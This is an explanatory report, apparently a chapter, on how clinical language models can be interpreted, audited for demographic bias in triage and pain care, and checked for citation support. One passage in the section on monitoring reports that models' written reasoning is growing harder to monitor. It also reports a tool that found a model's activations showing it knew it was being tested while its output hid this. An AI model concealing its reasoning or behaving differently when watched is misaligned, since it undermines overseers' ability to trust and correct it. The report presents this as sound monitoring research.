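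1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a transcoder, whose features imitate what the model's neurons do.
2. They run a prompt, record the active features and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. They calculate the direct effect of each feature on later features and on the output, which is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection.
4. They drop the weakest links and group features with similar meanings.
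5. They suppress or strengthen some groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the imitation, which may reach the same output in a different way.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine.

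Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it became active. According to the graph, features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by features for blood pressure, and her other findings contributed less. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further signs of the disease, including the two that the model suggested. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, another possible cause of her pain, were also active.

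To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features. The features for signs of preeclampsia then switched off, and the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This shows that the preeclampsia features affected the answer. The experiment did not test how much each finding had helped activate those features, so only the graph supports the claim that pregnancy mattered most.

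The suppression may also have been stronger than switching the features off. In the first example in their paper, Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal value. A large enough change to a feature can alter an answer even if the feature normally has only a modest influence on it.

After suggesting visual disturbances, the model wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. The experiment supports that part of its explanation, which nobody could have confirmed from the text alone.

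A second case shows how a trace can fail to support a good explanation. A 45-year-old man had been tired and breathless for a month, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain, explaining that his symptoms fitted heart failure but chest pain would point to a more urgent heart problem. In the graph, breathlessness and swollen ankles fed into features for heart failure, as a doctor would expect. His symptoms fed only weakly into the features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model had weighed one diagnosis against the other.

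### How much the traces leave out

The researchers chose these textbook cases because the method worked on them. Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One source of loss is that a transcoder imitates the model's neurons imperfectly. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its output still differed from that of the real neurons by 21.7% on their measure of error. They also scored a graph for a representative prompt on a smaller research model. Features supplied about 80% of the input to the most important steps, but the graph could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. The rest came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

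The method also takes as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one token to another. The graph shows what information moved but not why the model selected it. When Ameisen and colleagues used a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph showed that the model answered B because a feature marking the text after "(B)" was active. It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Most experiments on medical reasoning use multiple-choice questions, the format for which attribution graphs are least informative.

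### From full explanations to monitoring

The teams that developed these methods have largely stopped aiming for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes the move by Google DeepMind's interpretability team towards practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced that Anthropic's team was concentrating on research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months.

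One reason to read a model's internal workings is that its written reasoning may be getting less useful for catching problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If this continues, a hospital that reads a model's reasoning to catch errors will find less evidence of them there.

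Newer tools translate activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool exposed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its output did not mention it. The researchers backed up these findings with other methods.

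Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the activations, not for being true, so a description could contain a convincing detail that has no basis in the activations, much as stated reasoning can. Even an accurate description shows only what information is present. The tool can pick up a user's occupation from context, for instance, but only a separate test can show whether that affected the answer. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind in monitors that Anthropic already runs, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

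### What a hospital can do now

Hospitals that use a commercial model usually receive its text but not its activations, so they can't apply these methods themselves. They can ask whether the vendor has done so. A useful answer would include the model version, what the vendor changed inside the model, how that affected the output, and how many cases the method failed to explain. Diagrams of a few successful cases would be much weaker evidence.

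A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has more options. The free software package *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs and lets users change features, if someone has already trained transcoders for the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their translation tool for several open models. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved "lens", a simpler tool that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. They have published the code with a demonstration on an open Qwen model. A hospital's findings from these tools apply only to the model it examined, and may not hold after the hospital trains that model further on its own records.

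The effect of a fact stated in the question, such as the creatinine value, is easier to test by editing the question and asking again. Internal methods are more useful when the suspected cause is something the model has inferred. A hospital that suspected its model recommended low doses for anyone who seemed frail could look for features linked to frailty and suppress them, while leaving the patient's age, weight and creatinine unchanged. If the 82-year-old woman's dose then rose from 2.5 mg to 5 mg, the model had probably not been following the label, provided the features represented frailty and not old age or low weight.

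This work requires specialists. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained researcher can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes, but that covers only one prompt and excludes the considerable effort of training the transcoder beforehand. The method could help investigate a serious error or choose a model, but it would not suit a doctor who needs an answer during a consultation. Finding nothing wrong is also weak evidence that a model is safe because, as Lindsey and colleagues warn, the method could easily miss the part of the computation that matters.

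## Biased answers and why they are hard to see

Hospitals can test a model for bias by describing the same patient twice and changing only the patient's race, sex or income, in cases where that should make no difference to the answer. Few could search the model's internal workings for everything it might associate with these traits. Researchers have collected millions of answers by changing one detail in this way. Some of the differences they found in older models are small or absent in newer tests, but others remain. A doctor reading a single answer would notice hardly any of them.

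### The same patient under two labels

Asking about the 82-year-old woman on apixaban twice, once as a white patient and once as a Black one, is a counterfactual test. The changed detail could also be the patient's sex, income, housing, name or writing style. To allow for chance, testers use many cases and usually ask about each one several times. If pᵢ(A) is the probability that the model recommends a treatment for case i under label A, and pᵢ(B) the probability under label B, the gap is the average over all cases of

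pᵢ(A) − pᵢ(B)

A gap too large to be chance is bias unless a clinical difference justifies it.

Sometimes a clinical difference between patients justifies a different answer. A 25-year-old woman with sudden pain low in her abdomen needs a pregnancy test that a man with the same pain does not, because a pregnancy outside the womb can kill her. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of emergency triage, left 22 of its 9,368 cases out of the comparison between men and women because the condition was tied to the patient's sex. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) warns that forcing a model to give every racial group the same rate of positive answers can make it ignore relevant clinical facts.

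The use of race in kidney formulas is disputed. A widely used 2009 formula, CKD-EPI, estimated kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Defenders of the multiplier pointed out that Black participants in the studies behind it had better measured kidney function, on average, than other people with the same creatinine. Critics replied that race is a poor stand-in for whatever causes the difference, and that the multiplier could delay care. For example, US patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant once their kidney function falls to 20, and the multiplier raised an estimate of 18 to 21.

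In 2021 a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended estimating kidney function with a formula that leaves out race. The old formula, which included a race multiplier, tended to overestimate kidney function in Black patients, and the new one tends to underestimate it slightly. If a language model applies the multiplier today, its answer is outdated, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the same answer was biased in 2015.

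### How 190 changed answers can produce a gap of 7 points

In an invented example, testers describe 1,000 emergency patients twice, once with a high income and once with a low one. The model advises urgent imaging for 62% of them under the high-income label and 55% under the low-income label, a gap of 7 percentage points. The pairs of answers might look like this:

| | Low income: imaging | Low income: no imaging |
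|---|---|---|
| **High income: imaging** | 490 | 130 |
| **High income: no imaging** | 60 | 320 |

The answer changed with the patient's income in 190 of the 1,000 pairs, or 19%. In 130 of them only the high-income version got imaging, and in 60 only the low-income version did. Changes in opposite directions cancel when the two imaging rates are compared, so the gap between the rates is (130 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or 7 percentage points. The same two rates could come from as few as 70 changed answers or as many as 830. If the changes had split evenly, 95 each way, the gap would have been zero, even though 190 patients would still have received a different answer.

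Some of the flips would be noise, but noise is equally likely to go in either direction, so it adds flips without creating a consistent gap. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 4 to 10 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

Pairing also makes the bias much easier to detect. Testers would need about 300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. A hospital comparing its real high-income and low-income patients would need about 770 of each, and the comparison would work only if both groups were equally ill.

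### Where the bias could come from

Researchers have proposed several sources of bias, some better supported than others. The simplest is outdated medicine in the training text. In 2023 Omiye and colleagues asked four commercial models nine questions about discredited racial beliefs, five times each. Every model repeated some of these beliefs, and the answers changed from one run to the next. Nobody traced the claims to particular documents, but the models probably learned them from their training text.

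Models also exaggerate real links between groups and diseases. Zack and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4 described stereotyped patients when asked for example cases. Ahsan and Wallace had small open models from Google's Gemma 2 family write 500 patient histories for each of three conditions. The patient was Black in 88% of the histories about cocaine abuse and 99% of those about uterine fibroids. Fibroids are more common in Black women, but not nearly common enough to explain the 99%.

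Training data can also record unequal care as if it were correct. The best-known example is a US algorithm, not a language model, that selected patients for extra help. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. Language models may have learned similar patterns from medical text, but this is an inference, since outsiders can rarely inspect their training data.

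A counterfactual test would miss unequal treatment that is already in the patient's record. Suppose a nurse records a Black patient's pain as 5 out of 10 when the patient would call it 8. Both versions of the question would contain the 5. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), four models had to judge a patient's pain from a case that included a pain score. They returned exactly that score in 61% to 100% of answers, depending on the model, so they would usually have repeated the nurse's error.

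The way patients write can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of change to each of about 200 patient cases, including typos, extra spaces, capital letters, hesitant wording and more colourful wording. Four models then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a test. On average, the changes altered the advice about managing at home 7 percentage points more often than rerunning the original did. Colourful wording had the largest effect, at 13 points. The changes also led the models to wrongly advise patients to manage at home about 4 points more often. With extra spaces added, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

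A language model reworded the messages and may have accidentally changed their medical content. That can't explain the 6-point effect of extra spaces, because an ordinary program inserted them. The connection to real groups of patients is weaker, because typos and stray spaces were meant to represent people with limited English or little experience of computers, but no such patients wrote the messages.

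Doctors seem to react less than models to this sort of change. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on cases with the patient's sex or tone altered. GPT-4o was about as accurate as the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%). On altered cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, while the physicians gained 0.8. Selecting only these cases makes the physicians look steadier than they are, but it doesn't explain the models' losses.

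The same models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that preference training, which adjusts a model using people's rankings of its answers, may be partly responsible because it rewards general helpfulness and harmlessness instead of good clinical trade-offs. Young and Matthews think preference training may also teach models to take special care when a question states the patient's race. Both ideas are conjectures, since neither team compared a model before and after preference training.

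### Labels in emergency cases

One of the largest tests of bias, by Omar and colleagues, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports in *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients.

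Other labels led to more care. A later review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. According to the review, they recommended mental health assessment for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as for other groups. This extra care can harm patients too, since invasive procedures carry risks and an unnecessary psychiatric referral can distract from the real illness.

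The direction of bias also depends on the model and the task. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, Qwen suggested transferring uninsured patients more often but rated women's need for pain medication lower.

For *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews built 9,346 pairs of cases from real emergency records in Boston, changing the patient's sex and first name within each pair. Five models gave each patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers also ran the cases with name, age and sex removed.

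| Model | Pairs that flipped | Flips against women for each flip against men | Gap between the sexes in urgent ratings (levels 1 and 2) | Pairs that flipped with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 2.1 points | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 2.4 points | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 0.4 points | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 0.2 points | 13.5% |
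| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 0.7 points | 63.5% |

When DeepSeek's urgency ratings differed between the woman's and man's versions of a case, it rated the woman's version less urgent more than twice as often as the man's. For chest pain, 91 of these differences went against women and 10 against men. Comparing only the shares of women and men with urgent ratings would have shown little sign of this bias.

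Flip rates can also mislead. With name, age and sex removed, the two versions of a case should be identical, yet DeepSeek's answers still differed in 11.9% of pairs and Nemotron's in 63.5%. Much of the flipping in these two models was therefore probably noise. DeepSeek's bias showed in the direction of its flips, which leaned one way when the identifying details were present and split evenly once they were removed.

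*Instability Floors* (2026) measured this noise by rerunning unchanged prompts. One model's decisions differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs overall, but in 17.9% when the decision was whether to be cautious with a controlled drug. Without a baseline like this, it is hard to interpret findings such as the one in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of six models' answers to MedQA questions.

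Two other tests from 2026 found that models still respond to social circumstances. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all changed the urgency they assigned to identical symptoms when the question stated the patient's socioeconomic status. The paper describes the direction of this change as protective and attributes it to the models' assumptions about access to care. Only Gemini Flash responded reliably when a ZIP code was the sole clue to the patient's status.

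Aljohani and colleagues added single phrases about race, insurance, housing and similar matters to children's emergency cases, and told ten open models to ignore such information. The original Qwen2.5-7B still changed its triage level in 16% of comparisons, and a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases did so in 5%. Larger models and medical models were not reliably more consistent. Each altered case was compared with one that had no added phrase, so some of these changes may have been a response to extra text of any kind.

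### Pain treatment in newer models

Doctors in the US have long treated pain less fully in patients from racial minorities, and early tests suggested that language models would do the same. In 2021, Q-Pain, a set of test cases written by a clinician, showed differences by race and sex in how GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain. In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested newer models on 50 of the same cases and found no disadvantage for minority patients.

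The study tested 17 models in 24 configurations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama, most of them small or more than a year old. Each patient was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, and a man or a woman. The question either stated this or implied it through a name. Pain ratings differed from those for a white man by at most 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests across the whole study. Six did when the correction was applied within each model, and all six favoured Black patients. The results for opioids were less certain. In the least precise comparison, the data could not exclude a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often a model offered an opioid.

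The choice of model made a much bigger difference to the drug dose. In the same Q-Pain cases with white male patients, one configuration recommended the high dose in 6% of answers and another in 93%. All the models gave short answers in a fixed format, so the result may not hold for long notes or open conversation. It also does not cover the chest pain cases in which DeepSeek V3.1 put women at a disadvantage.

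The choice of names in a bias test can easily produce a false finding. In an earlier part of the study, Gemma 3 12B appeared to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's. Most of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. If the researchers had used only that name, they might have reported a bias against white men.

### Explanations that leave out the label

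When a model doesn't recommend urgent imaging for a low-income patient, its answer looks normal. Many patients with similar symptoms don't need a scan, and the model can give sensible medical reasons for waiting. Any bias is hard to detect because the doctor never sees what the model would have advised for a richer patient with the same symptoms.

A model's written reasons are unlikely to reveal bias, since models often leave out what changed their answer, as the hint tests showed. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, the stated reasoning mostly omitted the effect of a patient's status. Ahsan and Wallace found the same for race by changing how it was represented inside the model. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary described a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.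 In both Gemma 2 models, the top feature responded to "African American" and to some conditions that are more common in Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, imprisonment and gunshot wounds.

The researchers then strengthened this feature and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. When they strengthened a feature for white patients instead, the share fell by 1 point in the smaller model and rose by 9 in the larger. The models usually named the patient's race when told to, but none of their explanations of the risk mentioned it. The researchers chose how far to strengthen the feature partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the size of the effect should be treated with some caution. The experiment shows that the feature can change such a judgement,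 but not how much it affects judgements in ordinary use.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Suppressing the feature worked fairly well on a simple task. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, the share who were Black fell from 88% to 46%. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share only to 64%.

Suppression had very little effect on more realistic tasks. Ahsan and Wallace added the patient's race to real hospital notes and to the Q-Pain cases, and found small but statistically significant differences between Black and white patients in all five combinations of model and task. Suppressing every feature they could link to race left the gap unchanged in three combinations and reduced it slightly in two. They suspect that in complex cases the model's representation of race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic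 Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), a companion study of three open models, also found that the representation of race was more spread out than that of sex, and that researchers could locate and alter sex more reliably.

A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race did better, reducing the gap in four of the five combinations. In the fifth, it overcorrected and made the model more likely to suspect white patients of cocaine abuse. Instructions also had mixed results in *EQUITRIAGE*, where a request for fairness lowered Gemini's ratio of flips against women from 1.34 to 1.10 but barely changed DeepSeek's. The request also raised the share of flipped pairs in GPT-4.1 Nano from 9.9% to 38.1%.

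Removing the patient's name, age and sex almost eliminated Gemini's flips, with little loss of agreement with human triage. This approach is limited in medicine because many decisions, including how to estimate kidney function, require the patient's age and sex. It also leaves the patient's writing style in any message they wrote.

### Whether an audit needs an explanation

Mesinovic and colleagues treat the ability to check decisions for bias as part of explainability. Yet researchers found nearly all the gaps described here by comparing answers, without knowing how the models had reached them. A hospital can therefore detect bias in a model it can't explain. An explanation could even have misled the researchers, because a list of purely medical reasons makes a biased answer look fair.

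Comparing answers can sometimes also narrow down the cause of a bias. When Young and Matthews changed only the patient's sex, not the name, DeepSeek still favoured men, with 1.57 flips against women for each flip against men. Gemini's flips became evenly split between the sexes, so its bias depended on the name and sex changing together.

Internal methods are more useful for suggesting what to test. An audit covers only the labels and tasks that somebody chose to include, and few testers would think to check whether a model connects race with belligerence. Ahsan and Wallace had a reason to check because one feature responded to both "African American" and gunshot wounds.

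Hospitals often check a tool against what later happened to patients, but this type of audit can miss bias. DeepSeek would have passed such a check, and only the paired cases revealed the problem. Among patients it placed at the same triage level, the shares of women and men who were later admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 points, the joint smallest gap of the five models. Moving a few percent of women down a level probably changes these shares too little to notice.

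For apixaban, a hospital could write several hundred cases close to the label's thresholds, vary the patient's race by using several names for each group, and rerun some cases unchanged to measure how much the answers vary by chance. The label requires no adjustment for race, so any consistent difference in dose between groups would be bias. The hospital should test the exact system it uses. When Young and Matthews ran Gemma 3 12B through a different provider and at a different numerical precision, recommendations for the high opioid dose rose by about 25 percentage points, although the differences between groups did not change.

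A test like this needs no information about real patients' ethnicity, because the testers write the labels themselves. To find out whether staff record symptoms differently for different groups, the hospital would need real data, such as pain scores that patients enter themselves alongside those nurses record.

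## Tracing an answer to its sources

When a patient comes to harm, investigators have to explain a single answer, whereas a bias audit compares many. Traceability can then mean three things: tracing a claim to published evidence, tracing an answer to the patient data it was based on, or reconstructing how the system produced the answer. That reconstruction covers the model version, prompt, retrieved documents, settings and later edits.

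Suppose a man of 70 with atrial fibrillation, who weighs 80 kg and has a creatinine of 1.6 mg/dL, takes 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day on a model's advice and has a stroke. The model's answer linked to the FDA label, which reduces the dose only for patients who meet two of three criteria. He meets only the creatinine criterion, so he should have had the full dose. Investigators then find that the model's input gave his weight as 58 kg, a figure from another patient's letter that someone had scanned into his record by mistake.

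| What investigators trace | Question it answers | What they find here |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, to published evidence | Was the advice right for the patient described? | Yes, the label supports 2.5 mg for a man of 58 kg with this creatinine |
| The answer, to patient data | Was the description of the patient right? | No, the weight was someone else's |
| The answer, to the process behind it | What did the system do, and did anyone change the result? | Which model version answered, whether its input also held the correct weight, and whether the doctor saw the wrong one |

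A link beside the answer helps only with the first question. An investigator with only the link would probably conclude that the model had misread the label, when in fact it had applied the correct rule to the wrong weight.

### How a citation gets into an answer

A model without a search tool can generate references from its weights, producing a title or web address the same way it produces any other text. The reference may be real, combine details from several real sources, or be made up. The model may have learned the claim from the paper it names, but nobody can confirm that from the answer alone.

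With retrieval, the source comes first. In the usual setup, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, software splits documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the question and fetches the closest passages. If d is the retrieved text, the probability of each new token is

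P(next token | question, d, answer so far)

so d can influence every word of the answer.

Software can also add citations to an answer the model has already written by searching for pages that match it. The model wrote the answer without those pages, so they cannot have influenced it. Of the three methods, only retrieving documents before writing lets a cited document influence the answer.

A doctor can still check an answer if the system adds the link after writing it. But if the FDA changed the dose on the apixaban label, such a system could keep recommending the old dose and cite the new label for it. A system that reads the label before answering might change its answer.

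Repairing an answer's references after it is written can also make it look better sourced than it is. *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* reports that the citation score of the best of six medical research systems rose from 40.0 to 90.9 after researchers added a program that checked and replaced its references. One reader who reviewed the paper objects that the score shows only that the new references exist, not that they are relevant to the claims.

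Even when a model retrieves a source, its claim may not come from that source, because the model may have been able to give the same answer without it. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested models on textbook drug pairings, and the models got every pairing right with or without retrieved facts.

Altering the retrieved passage is a better test than deleting it, since a model that already knows the apixaban rule will give the same dose without the label. A tester could change the weight limit in a copy of the label from 60 kg to 50 kg and ask again about the 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kg. Under the altered rule she meets only the age criterion and should get 5 mg. If the model still answers 2.5 mg, it is probably relying on what it learned in training, even if it cites the label.

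### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well citations support an answer:

citation recall = statements supported by a cited source ÷ all statements

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose an answer makes 10 statements, 8 of them carry one citation each, and 6 of those citations support their statements. Recall is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%, and precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 75%. The two statements without a citation lower recall but have no effect on precision.

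A system can easily improve either citation precision or recall at the expense of the other. If it cited sources for only the three safest of its ten statements, it could reach 100% precision with 30% recall. If it cited a dozen pages for every statement, its recall would rise, but most of the citations might be useless. A vendor that quotes one figure should therefore have to give the other.

Some statements a doctor needs will not be in any publication. For example, "She meets two of the three criteria" follows from the label and the woman's record together, so a checker that reads only the label would mark it as unsupported. Recall below 100% is therefore not always a fault, especially in answers about individual patients.

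### The SourceCheckup study

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

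Their program, SourceCheckup, works in four steps, as they explained in an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024):

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a page from the Mayo Clinic's website, from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, or from a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The model under test answers and lists its sources.
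3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements, and the program downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source in the answer. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority view of three doctors on 88% of 284 pairs. The doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, so GPT-4 was about as reliable as a doctor at this task.

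The earlier version covered five models from January 2024 and 1,200 questions. Only one of the five could search the web.

| Model | Links that worked | Statements supported | Answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

The models without search generated web addresses from their weights. Wu and colleagues found archived copies of at most 6.5% of each model's broken links, which suggests that most of these pages had never existed. Between 44% and 68% of the working links from these models supported nothing in the answer, compared with 4% for GPT-4 with search.

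GPT-4 with search had a different weakness. It listed no sources for more than 20% of its answers. If those answers were about as long as the rest, they account for roughly two-thirds of its unsupported statements. The sources it did cite usually supported what it wrote.

The sources cited by GPT-4 with search fully supported close to 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only about 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit. Questions from the public are often open-ended, and some contain a false assumption that a model may accept. Patients may therefore get the worst citations, even though they are the least able to check a source.

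### Citations in current tools

The models in that table are long out of date, but newer tools have largely overcome only one of the problems, invented links. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. A classifier judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the cited statements it could check. The classifier was stricter than human readers, and after correcting for that the researchers estimated 56.7%, with a 95% interval of 45% to 69%.

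Another 4,996 statements, 20.8% of the total, were factual claims with no citation. Adding these to the 12,175 cited statements that the classifier could check gives a citation recall of about 40% (0.567 × 12,175 ÷ 17,171). One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but this advice was not on any of the cited pages.

The questions were longer and more complicated than most Google searches, which probably lowered the result. Agnoli and colleagues cite a study of simpler, non-medical searches in which only 11% of claims lacked support. But people with medical problems do ask complicated questions. Overviews cited no sources for 17.6% of high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of low-risk ones, though the difference was smaller among short questions.

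Agnoli and colleagues also scored each overview against criteria that physicians had written for the question. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no higher than the others (correlation 0.01), and those without citations did about as well as those with them. Gemini may answer mainly from its weights, Google may attach the citations afterwards, or the cited pages may be out of date. The researchers could not tell which of these explanations was true.

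Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, but a citation check covers only what an overview contains. This is another reason the accuracy and citation scores could be unrelated, even if the sources had shaped every sentence.

OpenEvidence, the search tool for clinicians, is much better at returning references that exist. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 references it returned for 150 prompts and confirmed none as invented. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of eleven studies, also found no invented references, though the tool's accuracy varied in complex cases.

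Lotan and colleagues did not examine whether the references supported the answers, and there is some evidence that references don't always do so. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked OpenEvidence about drug treatment and found that it summarised some of its sources inaccurately, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a librarians' group. Doctors are unlikely to catch many such errors because checking takes too long. The prompts in Lotan and colleagues' study returned an average of 33 references each, so even at one minute per reference, checking one answer would take more than half an hour.

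### Whether traceability costs accuracy

In June 2026 Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* that seemed to show a trade-off between traceability and performance. They compared three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) with two clinical tools that retrieve sources, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the general models outscored the clinical tools on all three sets of questions. On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, GPT-5.2 scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

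HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, with criteria written by physicians for each. A criterion carries positive points if a good answer should meet it and negative points if the answer should avoid it. The score is

points earned ÷ the most positive points available

with negative totals counted as zero. If the positive criteria are worth 7, 5 and 8 points, an answer that meets the first two but also makes a dangerous claim worth −8 scores (7 + 5 − 8) ÷ 20, or 20%.

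HealthBench Consensus is an easier version that keeps only a few criteria, all positive, on which physicians largely agree. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru concluded that the 88.0% must come from this version. In their own test, GPT-5.2 scored 46.5% on the full benchmark and 90.9% on Consensus. They argue that no model could score 88% on the full benchmark when the ideal answers supplied with it score only about 47%. This argument is not quite conclusive, since GPT-5.2 beat the ideal answers on Consensus, where they scored about 82%. But Agnoli and colleagues found a similar gap for AI Overviews, which scored 38.2% on all criteria and 84.2% on the consensus criteria alone.

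The correction leaves the five products in the same order but changes what the top score means, because a model can meet nearly all the basic criteria and still earn less than half the points on the full benchmark.

The companies behind the losing tools raised other objections. One was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the answers in training. OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann stands by the results and says the team disclosed its relevant interests. After peer reviewers raised the problem of leaked answers, the researchers had added 100 questions from physicians. Three physicians from a group of twelve rated each answer without knowing which product it came from. The general models did better on these questions too. UpToDate called the sample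 limited and impossible to reproduce, because the researchers released only some of the questions.

A second study found the opposite. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. Its largest lead, 38.8 points, was for the quality of its sources.

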